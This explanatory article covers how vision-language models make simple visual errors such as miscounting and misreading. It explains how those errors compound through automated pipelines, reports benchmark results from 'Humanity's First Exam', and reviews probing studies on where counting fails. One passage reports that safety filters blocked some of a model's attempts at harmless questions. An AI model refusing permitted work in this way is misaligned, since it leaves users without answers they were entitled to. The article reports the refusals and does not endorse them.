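# Simple visual errors in AI systems and how they spread through automated pipelines

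## Simple visual tasks, pipelines and the arithmetic of repeated errors

Simple visual errors are mistakes that AI systems make about images most people read at a glance, such as miscounting the cups on a table, reading a 7 as a 2 or following an arrow in the wrong direction. Such a mistake is usually trivial on its own, but it can matter a great deal when other machines or people act on the answer. Suppose a roadside camera photographs a licence plate ending in 7, and the reading software outputs a 2. A second program finds the misread number in a list of stolen cars and sends an alert, and a police officer stops the car. The second program made the comparison correctly and the officer responded to a genuine match, but nobody rechecked the misread character.

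In a simple visual task, the answer is something an ordinary adult can see in a picture without training: how many objects there are, which character or colour something is, where it lies or which way it points. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) largely from such tasks. To check that the tasks were easy, they had four people try the first question of each group using only pen and paper, and kept the group only if at least three solved it. The visual questions took a median of one minute. The benchmark tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A licence plate reader does only one job, but its output enters the next stage of a pipeline in the same way.

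A pipeline is a sequence of stages, some automated and some human, each acting on the previous stage's output. A cascade is the spread of one stage's error into the outputs or actions of later stages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how cascades happen among AI agents (language models that plan and act in a loop): the receiving agent accepts a wrong output as valid input, and the consequences often broaden at each step. Errors can spread in the same way through pipelines that include cameras and clerks.

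Cascades depend heavily on silent errors, which are wrong outputs that carry no sign of being wrong. A plate reader fails silently when it returns a plausible but wrong plate, whereas a result of "unreadable" would reveal the failure. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in teams of language-model agents, where a task sent to the wrong agent still comes back with a reasonable-looking answer.

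### What a later stage can do with an error

A later stage can simply pass the error on, as the list-matching program did, or magnify it, for instance by sending the false match to every patrol car in the district. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 study, describes the equivalent in language-model agents, where a coordinating agent turns a local error into a global one by broadcasting one corrupted premise to all its workers. The coordinator can keep such an error local by checking the workers' results against independent evidence.

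A stage absorbs an error when the wrong value makes no difference to the result. If the misread plate doesn't match anything on the list, nothing happens and no one learns of the misreading. *Supporting Early-Safety Analysis of IoT Systems by Exploiting Testing Techniques* (2023) reports a test of this in a simulated irrigation controller. The researchers fed every combination of the fault types they had defined into the controller's two inputs and compared the outputs. The unit caps voltage at 5 volts, and this cap sometimes removed a fault and sometimes turned it into a fault of another kind. The engineers had expected faults to pass through unchanged.

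Catching an error means detecting it and acting on it. A gate is a check between two stages that can stop an output, correct it or send it back. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed rules at each handoff, such as format and range checks, or a separate model that flags implausible outputs. A format rule would reject a plate with too many characters, but it would let through the plate with a 7 misread as a 2, because the format is still valid. Catching that error requires a second source of information about the car, such as the make and colour in its registration record. A system can also abstain, passing the case to another system or a person instead of answering. This replaces some silent errors with visible gaps, but only if the system has some measure of its own uncertainty.

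The information needed to catch an error is often available before a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. When an agent had misread or dropped an observation, the failure showed after a median of 8.5 steps, compared with five for invented facts. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it includes only ten runs with a misread or dropped observation and a language model did the labelling.

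### The arithmetic of a chain

Engineers have a standard formula for a chain that works only if every link works. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, presents it as the series model, by analogy with components in a series circuit. If the first stage is right with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, then

P(whole chain right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

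and for n equally reliable stages this is pⁿ.

The best model in Kelly and colleagues' test got 97.8% of single attempts right. With that accuracy at every stage, a chain succeeds about 80% of the time over 10 stages and about 33% over 50. By the 32nd stage, more than half of all runs contain an error. For 95% of runs to get through 50 stages without an error, each stage would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−εN) on the chance of success over N steps with an error rate of ε per step. A chain will therefore probably fail once its length approaches 1/ε, which is about 45 steps in this example.

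The formula pⁿ depends on three assumptions that real systems violate: stages fail independently, no later stage corrects an earlier mistake, and every stage must be correct for the result to be correct.

Errors at different stages are not independent when the stages share something, such as a blurred photograph or an underlying model. Errors are correlated when several models, runs or reviewers fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

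If each stage's average accuracy is held fixed, a chain succeeds more often when its errors cluster on the same inputs. Two stages that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of runs if they fail independently, but in 90% if they fail on exactly the same inputs. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which treats pⁿ as an "intuition pump", warns instead that clustered errors can push true success below it. A chain falls below pⁿ when a stage performs worse in service than in the test that supplied its p, as can happen with a plate reader tested only on sharp daylight photographs. The exact version of the formula, used in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), avoids this problem by making each factor the probability that a stage is right given that all the earlier ones were. Correlation is most harmful at the gates, because a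 checker with the same weaknesses as the plate reader will approve the errors it is meant to stop.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that ordinary computers lose and flip bits all the time. Error correction repairs these bits so well that people can treat the machine as exact. A gate can also make a pipeline much more reliable. Suppose a gate after each of the 50 stages finds and repairs nine errors in ten and never spoils a right answer. The error rate per stage drops from 2.2% to 0.22%, and the success rate of the whole chain rises from 33% to about 90%.

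Many steps are not necessary to the final result. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A model's performance on other tasks correlated closely with how well it predicted about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text, and hardly at all with how well it predicted the rest. A forecast that treats every token as a necessary step is therefore far too pessimistic. Similarly, misreading the fax number on an invoice probably has no consequences, whereas misreading the total costs money.

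### Rare events and false alarms

A single accuracy figure also leaves out the base rate, which is how often the thing a system looks for appears in the cases it examines.

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 bags, 10 of which contain a gun. It detects 90% of the guns and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless bags. That makes 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector judges about 99% of all bags correctly. If 10,000 of the bags contained a gun, the same detector would raise 9,000 real alarms and 900 false ones. About 91% of its alarms would then be real, solely because the base rate of guns is higher.

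Human review helps in the first setting, though less than one might hope. If a reviewer dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps every real one, 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones reach the police, so roughly 15% of the alarms they receive are real. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer does not tend to be fooled by the same bags as the machine, but a shape that looks like a gun to a detector may well look like one to a person seeing the same grainy frame.

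### One success and repeated success

A deployed system usually handles the same kind of task many times, so it matters whether it succeeds every time or only most of the time. The usual headline score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at the same task are correct. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not customer service, where the system gets only one attempt at a refund request.

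Suppose a model tries one question six times and answers correctly five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. To find pass^4, count the ways of picking four attempts out of the six. There are 15, and 5 of them leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Its pass@4 is 100%, since any four of the attempts include a success. In general, for c correct answers in n attempts,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

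where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A benchmark averages this over all its questions.

For independent attempts, pass^k is defined as the model's true success rate raised to the power k, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out. If the true rate were known to be 5/6, pass^4 would therefore be (5/6)⁴, or 48%. But six attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, and raising a rough estimate to the fourth power gives a result that is too high on average. Counting combinations avoids that bias.

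The reliability floor is an even stricter standard. It is how often a model gets every answer right across repeated attempts at a task and its close variants. Kelly and colleagues measure it on families of four similar questions, as the probability that four attempts at each question, sixteen answers in all, are all correct.

### Random slips and consistent errors

Two systems can have the same pass@1 but need different remedies. For example, two plate readers might each process the same ten photographs many times. Reader A reads each photograph correctly nine times in ten, with random errors. Reader B always reads the same nine photographs correctly and always misreads the tenth. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but pass^4 is 66% for A and 90% for B.

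If each reader runs three times per photograph and the majority answer is kept, A's accuracy rises to about 97%. B's stays at 90%, because it misreads the same plates in the same way on every run. Worse, the agreement between runs looks like confirmation. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they planted faults in a chain of agent steps. When a fault left a plausible but wrong value in place, retrying reproduced the error. Correcting a consistent error requires a different source of information, such as a second photograph from another angle or a checker that does not share the reader's weakness.

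Even when an error is random, the pipeline will retry only if something indicates that the first reading may be wrong. Majority voting avoids this problem by always taking three readings, which requires three times the compute.

Current models make both consistent and intermittent errors. Averaged over the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, roughly half of the shortfall on question families came from questions a model missed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it missed on only some attempts. A model that misses a question six times could still get it right on a seventh attempt, but is unlikely to.

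## Humanity's First Exam: how often the best models fail easy questions

The figures on consistent and intermittent errors come from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published on 24 November 2026. Six of the nine authors work at Google DeepMind. The paper measures how often a model gets wrong problems that most people can solve in a minute or two, whereas most benchmarks for leading models use ever harder problems to find the limit of what a model can do.

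### Building the test

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. From these and other lists of failures, they assembled a pilot set of 500 questions, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reading text in a picture or putting a list in order. In May and June 2026 they wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a strong model. At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini 3.1) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. This left 321 questions, known as seeds.

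The team then wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and sometimes the right answer, while keeping the skill and the difficulty the same. Each variant also had to produce at least one failure on the panel, which had by then grown to seven models. The team could not get four such variants from six of the seeds, so 315 families of five questions remained.

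One counting question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front "do not have steam rising from them". The answer is four. Another question shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. This question is a variant of a seed question that asks for the colour of each word's second letter. Other variants ask about the vowels in a phrase and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each question was supposed to test one skill, but the questions in this family mix colour recognition with a little spelling.

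The team kept only questions that some model had failed, so the scores probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions of the same kind. This selection is less of a problem for comparing new models, since 16 of the 18 that Kelly and colleagues tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. Still, a picture that Claude Opus 4.7 misread may well be hard for its successors too.

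Next, 251 of the 315 seeds passed the human test. The team then audited the remaining families and removed 115, nearly half, because the seed or several variants were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer or had drifted from the original task. Finally, the team dropped one variant from each family. It dropped a variant the audit had flagged if there was one, and otherwise a redundant variant that models usually got right, which made the test slightly harder. This left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, of which 316 include an image. The team published 112 questions and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

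People also miss some of these "easy" questions. Individuals answered the final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the team had already removed every seed that two or more of the four people missed. Across all 315 candidates, the figure was 80.3%. A reviewer attributed nearly all of the misses to slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

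The best models therefore make fewer errors on a single attempt than one unaided person does. Nobody measured how often a person gets a whole family right repeatedly, because the human testers saw only the seeds and answered each one once. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of error on every answer, they would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors are surely less random than that, but the benchmark doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models at these tasks.

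Humanity's First Exam shows that models fail on questions that people answer without trouble. All four people solved the seed in 86 of the 136 families, and models did slightly worse on those seeds than on the other 50, solving them in 89% of single attempts compared with 93%.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Each model answered every question six times. It had no tools, so it could not, for example, run a program to enlarge part of an image. For a family of four questions, let c₁ to c₄ be the number of correct answers out of six on each question. The family measure, family pass^4, multiplies together the pass^4 scores of the four questions:

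family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

Kelly and colleagues average this chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen over the 136 families.

The measure is severe because it multiplies the scores of the four questions in a family. A question scores 1 if the model answers it correctly in all six attempts, 1/3 for five correct answers and 1/15 for four. With three or fewer, the question scores zero, and so does the whole family. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 attempts right therefore scores 33%, and one that always solves three of the questions but always misses the fourth scores zero.

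Family pass@4, the most lenient measure, is the probability that at least one of the sixteen answers is correct. The top 12 models score between 99.3% and 100%. Kelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of the underlying ability. A model can miss three of a family's four questions on every attempt and still score 100%, as long as it reliably solves the other one. The scores on single questions are better evidence, and they suggest that the conclusion is wrong for the best model.

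An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Claude Fable 5.2, from a rival developer, then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. It did not review the answers marked right, so it could not catch wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Most answers are a number or a few words, so grading mistakes of either kind should be uncommon.

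A smaller benchmark, ObviousBench, avoids the problem by using fixed programs as graders. Its draft website, *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, describes short questions that a careful person can answer directly, including questions about counting characters, spelling, simple arithmetic and negation. Its author, Allcock, issued a preprint in July 2026. ObviousBench scores format separately, so a correct answer with extra prose still counts as correct. Its listed tasks are all text-based, which makes automatic grading easier but means it can't measure visual errors.

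### The scores

The table gives Kelly and colleagues' results for eight of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting tested. The last two columns show the family measure separately for 40 families on mathematics and rule-following and 51 on vision.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Mathematics families | Vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
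| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

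The top five models each get more than 95% of single attempts right, but they average 85.8% on the family measure. Small gaps in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) also widen on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on the family measure. The margin of error is about 4 points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5 for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the order of closely ranked models is uncertain, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is far too large to be chance.

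Claude Opus 5.5's score is low partly because Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its attempts, all at harmless questions. If these refusals and a few answers that hit the length limit counted as correct, its family score would be 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count both as failures, which is reasonable for a test of everyday usefulness, though in a pipeline a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

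GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated on a few questions. The published rates are only possible if it missed 11 questions on all six attempts, which accounts for 66 of its 73 wrong answers. This is why it gets sixteen in a row right much more often than the roughly 70% of the time expected if it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every attempt.

This is why four tries raise its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Rerunning the model or taking a vote among its runs would leave nearly all of its errors uncorrected. Across all 18 models, however, consistent failures make up only about half of the shortfall. GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model, gains more than ten points from four tries, if there is a way to pick out the right answer.

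With so few missed questions, the quality of each question matters more. One faulty reference answer would produce six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 errors and lower its family score by about 0.7 points. The audit makes it unlikely that many such faults remain, but errors in the test could account for some of the last few points between this model and a perfect score.

### What the models get wrong

Most of the difficulty comes from images. On the family measure, the top nine models score between 83% and 97% on families without images and between 64% and 89% on families with them. GPT-6.2 Astra has the smallest drop of any model, at 8 points. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which handles text families well, drops by more than 45 points.

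People had the reverse pattern. On the 315 candidate seeds, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%), whereas the 18 models ranged from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the models' figures cover only the final 136 seeds and the team chose every question for its ability to make models fail. The order of the categories is more informative. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. A designer who chooses which pipeline steps to check by how difficult they feel will tend to check the wrong ones.

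To find the causes, the team identified all 1,492 pairings of a model with a question it had answered wrongly at least once. Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each pairing, along with the question and any image, and assigned a main cause. Weighted by the number of wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception. In the largest group, 31% of all wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image. In another 23%, it miscounted. Because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the 18 models tested, the team repeated the exercise with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was also among them. The two judges chose the same cause in 84% of pairings, and their figures for the share of perception errors differed by one percentage point.

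Many of the wrong answers were near misses. In 40% of the pairings, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. (The second judge put the overall share at 32%, so what counts as a near miss depends somewhat on the judge.) Near misses are hard for a pipeline to catch. If a shelf holds 12 boxes and a model reports 11, the number passes any range check a warehouse is likely to use, while a report of 400 would not.

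Occlusion, where one object partly covers another, played a part in 16% of the pairings. These cases came from only 53 questions, with scenes such as overlapping keys on a ring. In a further 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved a familiar version of the question instead, for instance giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the team had altered.

Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95% failed silently by returning a wrong answer, and the rest were mostly refusals and answers cut off at the length limit. Only 4% of the wrong answers gave nothing definite, though some included a doubt or an alternative. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failed pairings, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Sending every hedged answer to a person would work as a filter only if models hedge less when they are right. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers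 for hedging, so this test can't show whether they do.

Google's Gemini generated most of the pictures, and the rest were diagrams, screenshots and photographs. Generated scenes can contain flaws, such as a mug that merges into its neighbour, and a model could then fail because the picture has no clear answer. The human testers' accuracy on visual questions suggests that this was rare. The choice of generator did not favour Google's models either, since OpenAI's scored highest on questions with images. Applying the results to deployed systems is harder, because a tidy generated scene has little in common with a dim frame from a school corridor, and error rates on one poorly predict error rates on the other.

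### What extra reasoning can fix

Current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much. If errors on easy questions came from too little reasoning, more reasoning should remove them. Kelly and colleagues tested this by running the same models at low and high reasoning settings.

The high setting raised the average reasoning length of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, from 29 tokens to 6,616. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematics and rule-following families, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision families. With only 51 vision families, a 3.1-point increase could easily be due to chance.

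The same pattern held on average across the 18 models. Extra reasoning added 28.5 points on questions with strict rules, such as a ban on certain letters or an exact word count, but only 5.7 points on reading text in images, 2.0 on arrows and pointers, and 1.9 on counting objects.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the gains on text to models correcting procedural slips. A model that has to reverse a list can write the list out, reverse it item by item and compare the two. The same effort does little for pictures, probably because the reasoning consists of text and starts from whatever the model has already extracted from the image. If the model has registered two overlapping keys as one, a longer chain of reasoning will still add up the wrong number of keys. The next section covers the causes inside the model.

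Individual models depart from the average in both directions. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% on the vision families, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the few models that could run with no reasoning at all, scored 14.9% on vision that way, 30.5% with a little reasoning and 29.2% with a lot. Some reasoning seems to help with images, at least in small models, but adding more doesn't reliably improve results. A company that pays for longer reasoning at every stage of a pipeline may get much better arithmetic without reducing the number of misread images.

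### Different models fail on the same pictures

A model that misses one question in a family usually gets the others right. Each of the top 12 models failed on only one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5% is only about three points higher than expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. Testing a model on a few sample images therefore gives little assurance that it will get the next image of the same kind right.

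Different models, however, tend to fail the same questions. In 122 families at least two of the 18 models failed, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for at least half of all the failed attempts. Where three or more models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, getting it wrong on 78 of their 90 attempts. The other three questions in that family had only 11 failures across all 18 models.

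The number of models that reject the reference answer raises the question of whether it is wrong. The family passed the team's audit, whose reviewers found the task consistent and the answer unambiguous. But the human testers solved only seeds, and this question was a variant, so no independent person confirmed that it is easy. A human result for that picture would strengthen the case. The general pattern covers more than a hundred families, so it doesn't depend on this question.

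Shared errors weaken a pipeline's safeguard of having a second company's model check the first one's reading. Suppose each model misreads 5% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of images. If the second model also misread half of the images that the first misread, both would be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

The checker may still be useful in those cases, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If one counts 11 boxes and the other 13 when there are 12, the mismatch would indicate an error. Kelly and colleagues counted failures but did not report how often the wrong answers matched, so their data don't show how many shared failures a comparison would catch.

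Taking a second photograph of the same scene may be a better way to check a model's answer than asking a second model. Models usually answer the other questions in a family correctly, so their errors seem to depend on details of the particular image, such as where two objects overlap. A photograph from another angle would change those details. The evidence is indirect, because the variants in a family show different scenes with different answers, and the test did not include two photographs of the same scene.

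## Counting stones on a Go board: why models miscount what they can see

A vision-language model passes an image through several components before it writes an answer, and a miscount could begin in any of them. To find where, researchers compare the information available inside the model with its final answer. In most models they have examined this way, the early components hold enough information for a correct answer, and the error arises when the language model turns that information into a number or a word.

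### How an image becomes an answer

Software first resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. A neural network called an image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing that part of the image and its surroundings. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, a patch is 16 pixels wide, and the model merges each two-by-two block of patches, so one vector covers a square 32 pixels wide. A smaller network, the projection, converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image vectors together with the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

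Each step can lose information. Resizing can blur a small character before it reaches the encoder, and two overlapping keys can end up in the same patch. The encoder can drop exact positions, because developers often train it on photographs with captions, and captions rarely include the distance between two objects. In most models, the encoder also processes the image without access to the question, so a question about the gap between two circles can't direct it to that gap. The projection can then lose detail. The language model can receive everything it needs and fail to use it, or give the most common answer to that kind of question.

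The remedy depends on which step is at fault. A sharper camera won't help much if the language model already receives the right information.

### A model that counts to 49

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a tiny model from scratch to control which numbers its training included. Its image encoder and language model have two layers each, compared with 64 in the language model of Qwen3-VL-32B.

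The task is to count the black stones on a Go board. Each of the board's 361 points fits exactly into one patch, so no stone overlaps another or straddles two patches. The researchers added white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so that the model couldn't estimate the answer from how full the board looked.

In the first phase of training, the language model learned to count a particular character in strings of text, with up to 99 occurrences. In the second, the whole model learned to count stones in images, but only up to 49, while the text training continued up to 99. By the end, the model could use the numbers from 50 to 99 correctly for text, but its training had never paired them with an image.

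The model counted characters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy on images dropped to zero from 50 onwards. Its accuracy on text collapsed in the same way at 100, just past the end of the text training range, so it hadn't learned a general rule for counting in either form. What it had learned about larger numbers in text didn't carry over to images.

The wrong answers clustered on a few values. Many were 49, the largest count in the image training. In other cases, the model answered with a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no number at all. The model writes numbers digit by digit, so a 5 might be the first digit of an unfinished number in the fifties.

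### Reading the stones from inside the model

Pang and colleagues used a linear probe to find out whether the encoder had registered the extra stones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors without changing the network. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. Because the probe does so little computation, if it succeeds, the vectors must already contain the information in an easily readable form.

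The probe examined the vector for each point on the board and answered whether it held a black stone. If f(zᵢ) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no at point i, the probe's count is

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

The difference between the probe's count and the true number measures the error up to the end of the encoder, and its difference from the model's written answer measures the error added afterwards. If a board has 75 stones and the probe finds 75 but the model answers 49, the first error is 0 and the second is 26.

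Pang and colleagues trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, then tested it on boards with up to 120. The probe's error stayed at practically zero throughout, while the error added after the encoder rose sharply at 50 stones. This rules out the explanation that the encoder blurs crowded boards.

However, the probe only detects whether there is a stone at each point, and the researchers' own program adds up the results, so this doesn't show that the model contains the total. Pang and colleagues call the sum the "hidden number", but they recovered only a map of the stones from the model.

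A probe may read information that the model does not use in its answer. To test for this, the researchers took boards within the training range and hid the vectors for a few black stones from the language model. When they hid up to three stones, the model's count fell by exactly that number in nearly every case. When they hid five, it fell by exactly five in about three-quarters of cases. The model was therefore using the vectors that the probe had identified.

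Another test measured whether the model still had any sense of quantity beyond 49 stones. The model received a board and a string of text and had to say whether the number of stones matched the number of characters. Accuracy stayed above 70% for boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%, although it declined towards the upper end. At 100 stones it fell to about 50%. So the model had some usable information about quantities it couldn't state, though much less than an exact count would provide.

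Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails at the last step, connecting a quantity to the right number. They also argue that it handles visual and written quantities in separate circuits, because the attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions) needed for the two kinds of counting didn't overlap in 74% of cases. But this language model has only four heads. If each task depended on one head picked at random, the two would differ 75% of the time anyway. The experiment convincingly places the failure after the encoder, but it is less clear whether the model fails to add up the stones or to name the sum.

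### How far the result extends to larger models

The Go-board model failed on numbers left out of its training. Leading models have surely trained on images of a dozen boxes, yet they still miscount smaller groups, sometimes because the objects overlap, which the Go board rules out by design. The experiment shows one way a model can miscount objects that its encoder has registered, but it can't show that this is why GPT-6.2 Astra miscounts mugs.

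Pang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a 2025 model, more closely. They used a smaller board of 6 × 6 points with up to 20 black stones, and prompted the model to reason before answering. It was accurate up to about five stones, little better than guessing above eight, and almost always wrong with 15. Yet a probe's count from the encoder's output was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes also recovered the information with more than 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model, and their accuracy dropped only slightly in the last 20 or so.

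The two models nevertheless make different kinds of error. Pang and colleagues argue that the small model's errors reveal a broken link because they are stuck at fixed values, whereas errors scattered around the true number would suggest mere uncertainty. Qwen3-VL's errors are scattered, yet Pang and colleagues interpret them as support for the broken link too. Since they fit the same explanation to both patterns, the errors are weak evidence about the final step. The finding that the encoder's output represents the stones still holds for both models.

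The paper also concludes that more training data won't be enough to solve the problem. Its own model counted perfectly up to the largest number of objects covered by its image training, so more data would at least raise that limit, but it might never produce a general ability to count.

All of these experiments need access to a model's internal vectors. Outside researchers can't get this access for the leading commercial models, so the evidence comes from open models, which are generally weaker.

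### Counting coloured blocks

In October 2026, researchers published a harder counting test with newer models. Each set of pictures shows an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. The model must report the number of blocks of each colour, and an answer is correct only if every count is right.

Thirty volunteers each answered one such question, and 28 (93.3%) got it right. The best of 16 models, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, answered 7.2% correctly. The others were smaller Gemma 4 models, the Qwen3.5 family, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL, GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading companies have since released stronger models, so the 7.2% figure doesn't measure the current best.

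The strict scoring explains only part of the gap. Even for a single colour present in the object, the 12 open models gave the right count only about a third of the time. Asking about one colour at a time didn't help.

Much of the difficulty came from the three-dimensional view. When the researchers laid the same blocks out as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of its remaining errors came from confusing gold and yellow, and treating these as one colour raised the score to 89.8%. Doing the same for the original views raised the score only from 3.0% to 6.0%.

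The encoder had still captured most of what the model needed. A probe on the vectors that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model recovered every colour count for 65.0% of the objects, while the model answered correctly for 3.0%. This probe was more powerful than the one on the Go board because it could select which patches to use. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since the probe had 800 training examples of exactly this task and the model had none. The researchers therefore trained the language model on the same 800 examples without changing the encoder or the projection, and its score rose to 68.6%. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the improvement came entirely from better use of the same visual information.

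### Circles, lines and blank images

Older models had similar gaps. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven tasks with simple shapes, such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. The four models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

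Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to decode the visual information it receives, although the paper's title suggests a failure of perception and some of the tasks began from the idea that the models' vision might be blurry. In two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5-vision, classifiers trained on the encoder's output solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, and the information was still present after the projection. The models' own answers were right on 73% and 84% of the circle questions, and on 33% and 38% of the line questions, where guessing gives 33%.

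A comparison of two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision supports this without relying on probes. The 0.5-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions have identical encoders, so the encoder can't explain why the larger one was much better at identifying a circled letter and counting shapes.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Hidden in plain sight*. They attached four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, without changing the encoders. They then solved each task both by comparing or processing the encoder's vectors directly and by asking the full model a multiple-choice question. As a control, they repeated the question with a blank image. The table gives some of the results for one encoder, DINOv2.

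| Task | Encoder's vectors | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Find the same point in another photograph of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the matching part on a different object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

In two of these tasks, the full model did worse with the picture than without it. It also chose answer letters in much the same pattern with or without an image, which suggests that it was mostly following the language model's tendencies. For the nearness task, Fu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate depth from the encoder's vectors, which gives the encoder some extra help. The other three rows involve no such training.

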